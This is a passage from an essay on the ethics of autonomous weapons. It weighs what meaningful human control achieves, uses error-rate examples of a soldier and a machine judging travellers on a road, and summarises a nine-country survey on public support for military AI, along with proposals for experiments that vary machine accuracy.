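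This seems right in the ridge case. A colonel who sends a machine there at dawn and cannot recall it controls it in much the way he controls a barrage, and we would blame him if he forgot that shepherds use the ridge. He can also set a time limit. If shepherds come up at a random hour on one day in ten, a machine that operates for a whole day has a one in ten chance of being there when they arrive, while one that stops after an hour has a one in 240 chance.

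The road into town is a harder case. An officer can restrict the machine to that road, to certain hours and to people who seem to be attacking, but the machine still has to judge each traveller, and the officer has not thought about any of them. Wood would deny that the machine judges anything, which would remove a premise of the right-reasons argument, but he assumes without argument that such systems are not agents and only execute processes. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, criticised a Dutch proposal because it left a weapon free of human restraint once deployed, which they found especially troubling among civilians. They also doubted that one strict rule should cover every weapon, since milder control may be enough for defences against incoming rockets. Together, these points suggest that the control needed depends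 on how much the machine is left to decide.

People want human control for different purposes, and a version that serves one may not serve another. Limits set in advance by a named officer can help a good deal in making somebody answer for wrongful deaths, but on the road they cannot ensure that someone decides about each death for the right reasons.

If the rule is meant to prevent mistakes, it still has some use once machines decide as well as soldiers, because a soldier and a machine together may do better than either alone. In the road example, each wrongly kills five of the 1,000 people. If the machine could fire only when a soldier who had judged the case for himself agreed, only people whom both misjudged would be wrongly killed. If their mistakes were unrelated, that would be about one person in 40,000. But either could also block a justified shot. If each failed to recognise one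 attacker in 100, about two in 100 would get through instead of one.

This works only if the soldier judges independently. Jungherr and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who monitor automated systems can lose their grasp of the situation. A soldier who approved whatever the machine proposed would prevent none of the five deaths, and an operator who approves a target every 45 seconds is probably closer to doing that than to judging independently. So there is a good case for human control even over machines that equal us, but it depends on giving people time to think. An army that cannot give them that time gains little from keeping them in the loop.

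### What the public objects to

In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues had the polling company Ipsos survey 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Respondents rated six uses of military AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each group of three, the AI supported human decisions in one use, acted with a person in the loop in another, and acted by itself in the third.

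Support was higher for the non-lethal uses, and it fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But people did not oppose military AI as such. The best predictor of overall support was whether respondents thought AI in general was beneficial, followed by how hawkish they were. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that some of these people may regard military AI as dangerous but necessary.

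The survey also measured principled opposition, the view that it is morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who held this view were less willing to support fully autonomous lethal force, but the view was not broadly related to support for military AI in general. This counts against the idea that the image of killer robots shapes what people think about every military use of AI. It also suggests that many people, like Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, distinguish between a machine that helps someone decide and one that decides by itself.

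The study does not show whether better machines would change participants' minds. The researchers did not tell them how accurate the weapons were, and say they did not study opposition that depends on outcomes. Earlier work by Horowitz and Maxey, which they cite, found that some people object to removing humans from the decision, while others object because of the results they expect. Even someone who agrees that machines should never decide who dies may be imagining machines that kill civilians.

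To separate objections of principle from objections to performance, researchers have to vary the machine's performance. They could describe the road into town to three randomly chosen groups and tell them all that soldiers wrongly kill five people in 1,000. They would tell the first group that the machine wrongly kills eight, the second that it kills five, and the third that it kills two. If 60 per cent of the first group opposed the machine, 40 per cent of the second and 25 per cent of the third, performance would be decisive for at least 35 people in every 100. The 25 per cent who opposed even the most accurate machine might object on principle, or they might not believe the figure, much as readers find it hard to believe that the Sociopathic Soldier will go on obeying the rules. The researchers would have to ask them what error rate they expected.

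The equal condition matters most for the right-reasons argument. If the machine also spared no soldiers from danger and cost the same as the patrol, Purves and his colleagues would expect people to prefer the patrol, and most people probably would. But some might prefer it only because it is familiar. To find out whether people object to the absence of moral reasons or only to machines, researchers could also ask them to choose between a patrol of ordinary soldiers and a patrol of sociopaths with the same record.

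Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show whether using the machines is permissible. If nearly everyone dropped their opposition once the machine saved three lives, they might be right to give those lives that much weight, or they might be overlooking a reasonable objection from the people killed. Majorities have approved of many wrongs in war. The results would be more useful for checking the claims of philosophers who base their arguments on what everyone supposedly feels about a sociopathic soldier.

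Public opinion counts for more in two places. The law of armed conflict refers to "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers, so lawyers can cite surveys as evidence of that conscience, though they disagree about how much legal force the phrase has. And in Sparrow's argument from custom, whether sending a machine is wrong depends partly on whether people regard it as an insult. Fully autonomous killing received the least support in China as well as in Europe and America, which is some evidence that the feeling is not merely Western. But the respondents were rating their support for a use of AI, and a person can think a weapon too dangerous to support without thinking that it shows contempt for the people it kills.
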